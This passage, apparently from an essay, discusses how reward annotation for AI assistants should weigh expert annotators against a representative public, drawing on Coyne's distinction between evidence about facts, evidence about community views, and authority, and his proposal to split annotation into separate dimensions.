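| Evidence about facts | At least one group is mistaken | Pool with more weight for reliable judges, or free the items that one group cannot assess |
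| Evidence about the community's views | Annotators do not know or share those views | Reword the question, or learn base rewards from everyone and take the weights from the public |
| Authority | People with a right to decide want something different | Keep the public's scale separate, or have the public write principles and vote on them |

If annotators can look up the dose of a medicine and most of the public can't, giving both groups equal weight on a question about the dose would make the reward less accurate, and nobody's right to decide is at stake. But when the question is whether an assistant should take sides on a disputed political issue, treating the public's answers as noisier versions of the annotators' answers would defeat the purpose of asking the public.

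Coyne calls the combination of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent", because selecting and correcting people for agreement with the developer removes the independence that authority requires. Pooling screened annotators with a representative public combines these two roles. It may produce a useful product, but the developer can't claim that the public decided how the model behaves. Coyne worries that such a claim would shift responsibility for harm onto people who never had control.

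Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own recruits, instructions and way of combining judgments. The developer might decide matters of style, people with relevant knowledge might judge accuracy, a representative sample might report what its community finds offensive, and another such sample might decide how to handle political controversy. This costs more than a single pipeline, and the boundaries between dimensions are open to dispute. For example, who won the 2020 American presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne treats whether an assistant should answer that question as a matter of authority.

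The separate scores also have to be weighted against each other when one response is more accurate and another is less offensive. Coyne argues that the same three roles apply to setting those weights. The developer could set them itself, estimate how the public makes the trade-off, or let a representative group decide.
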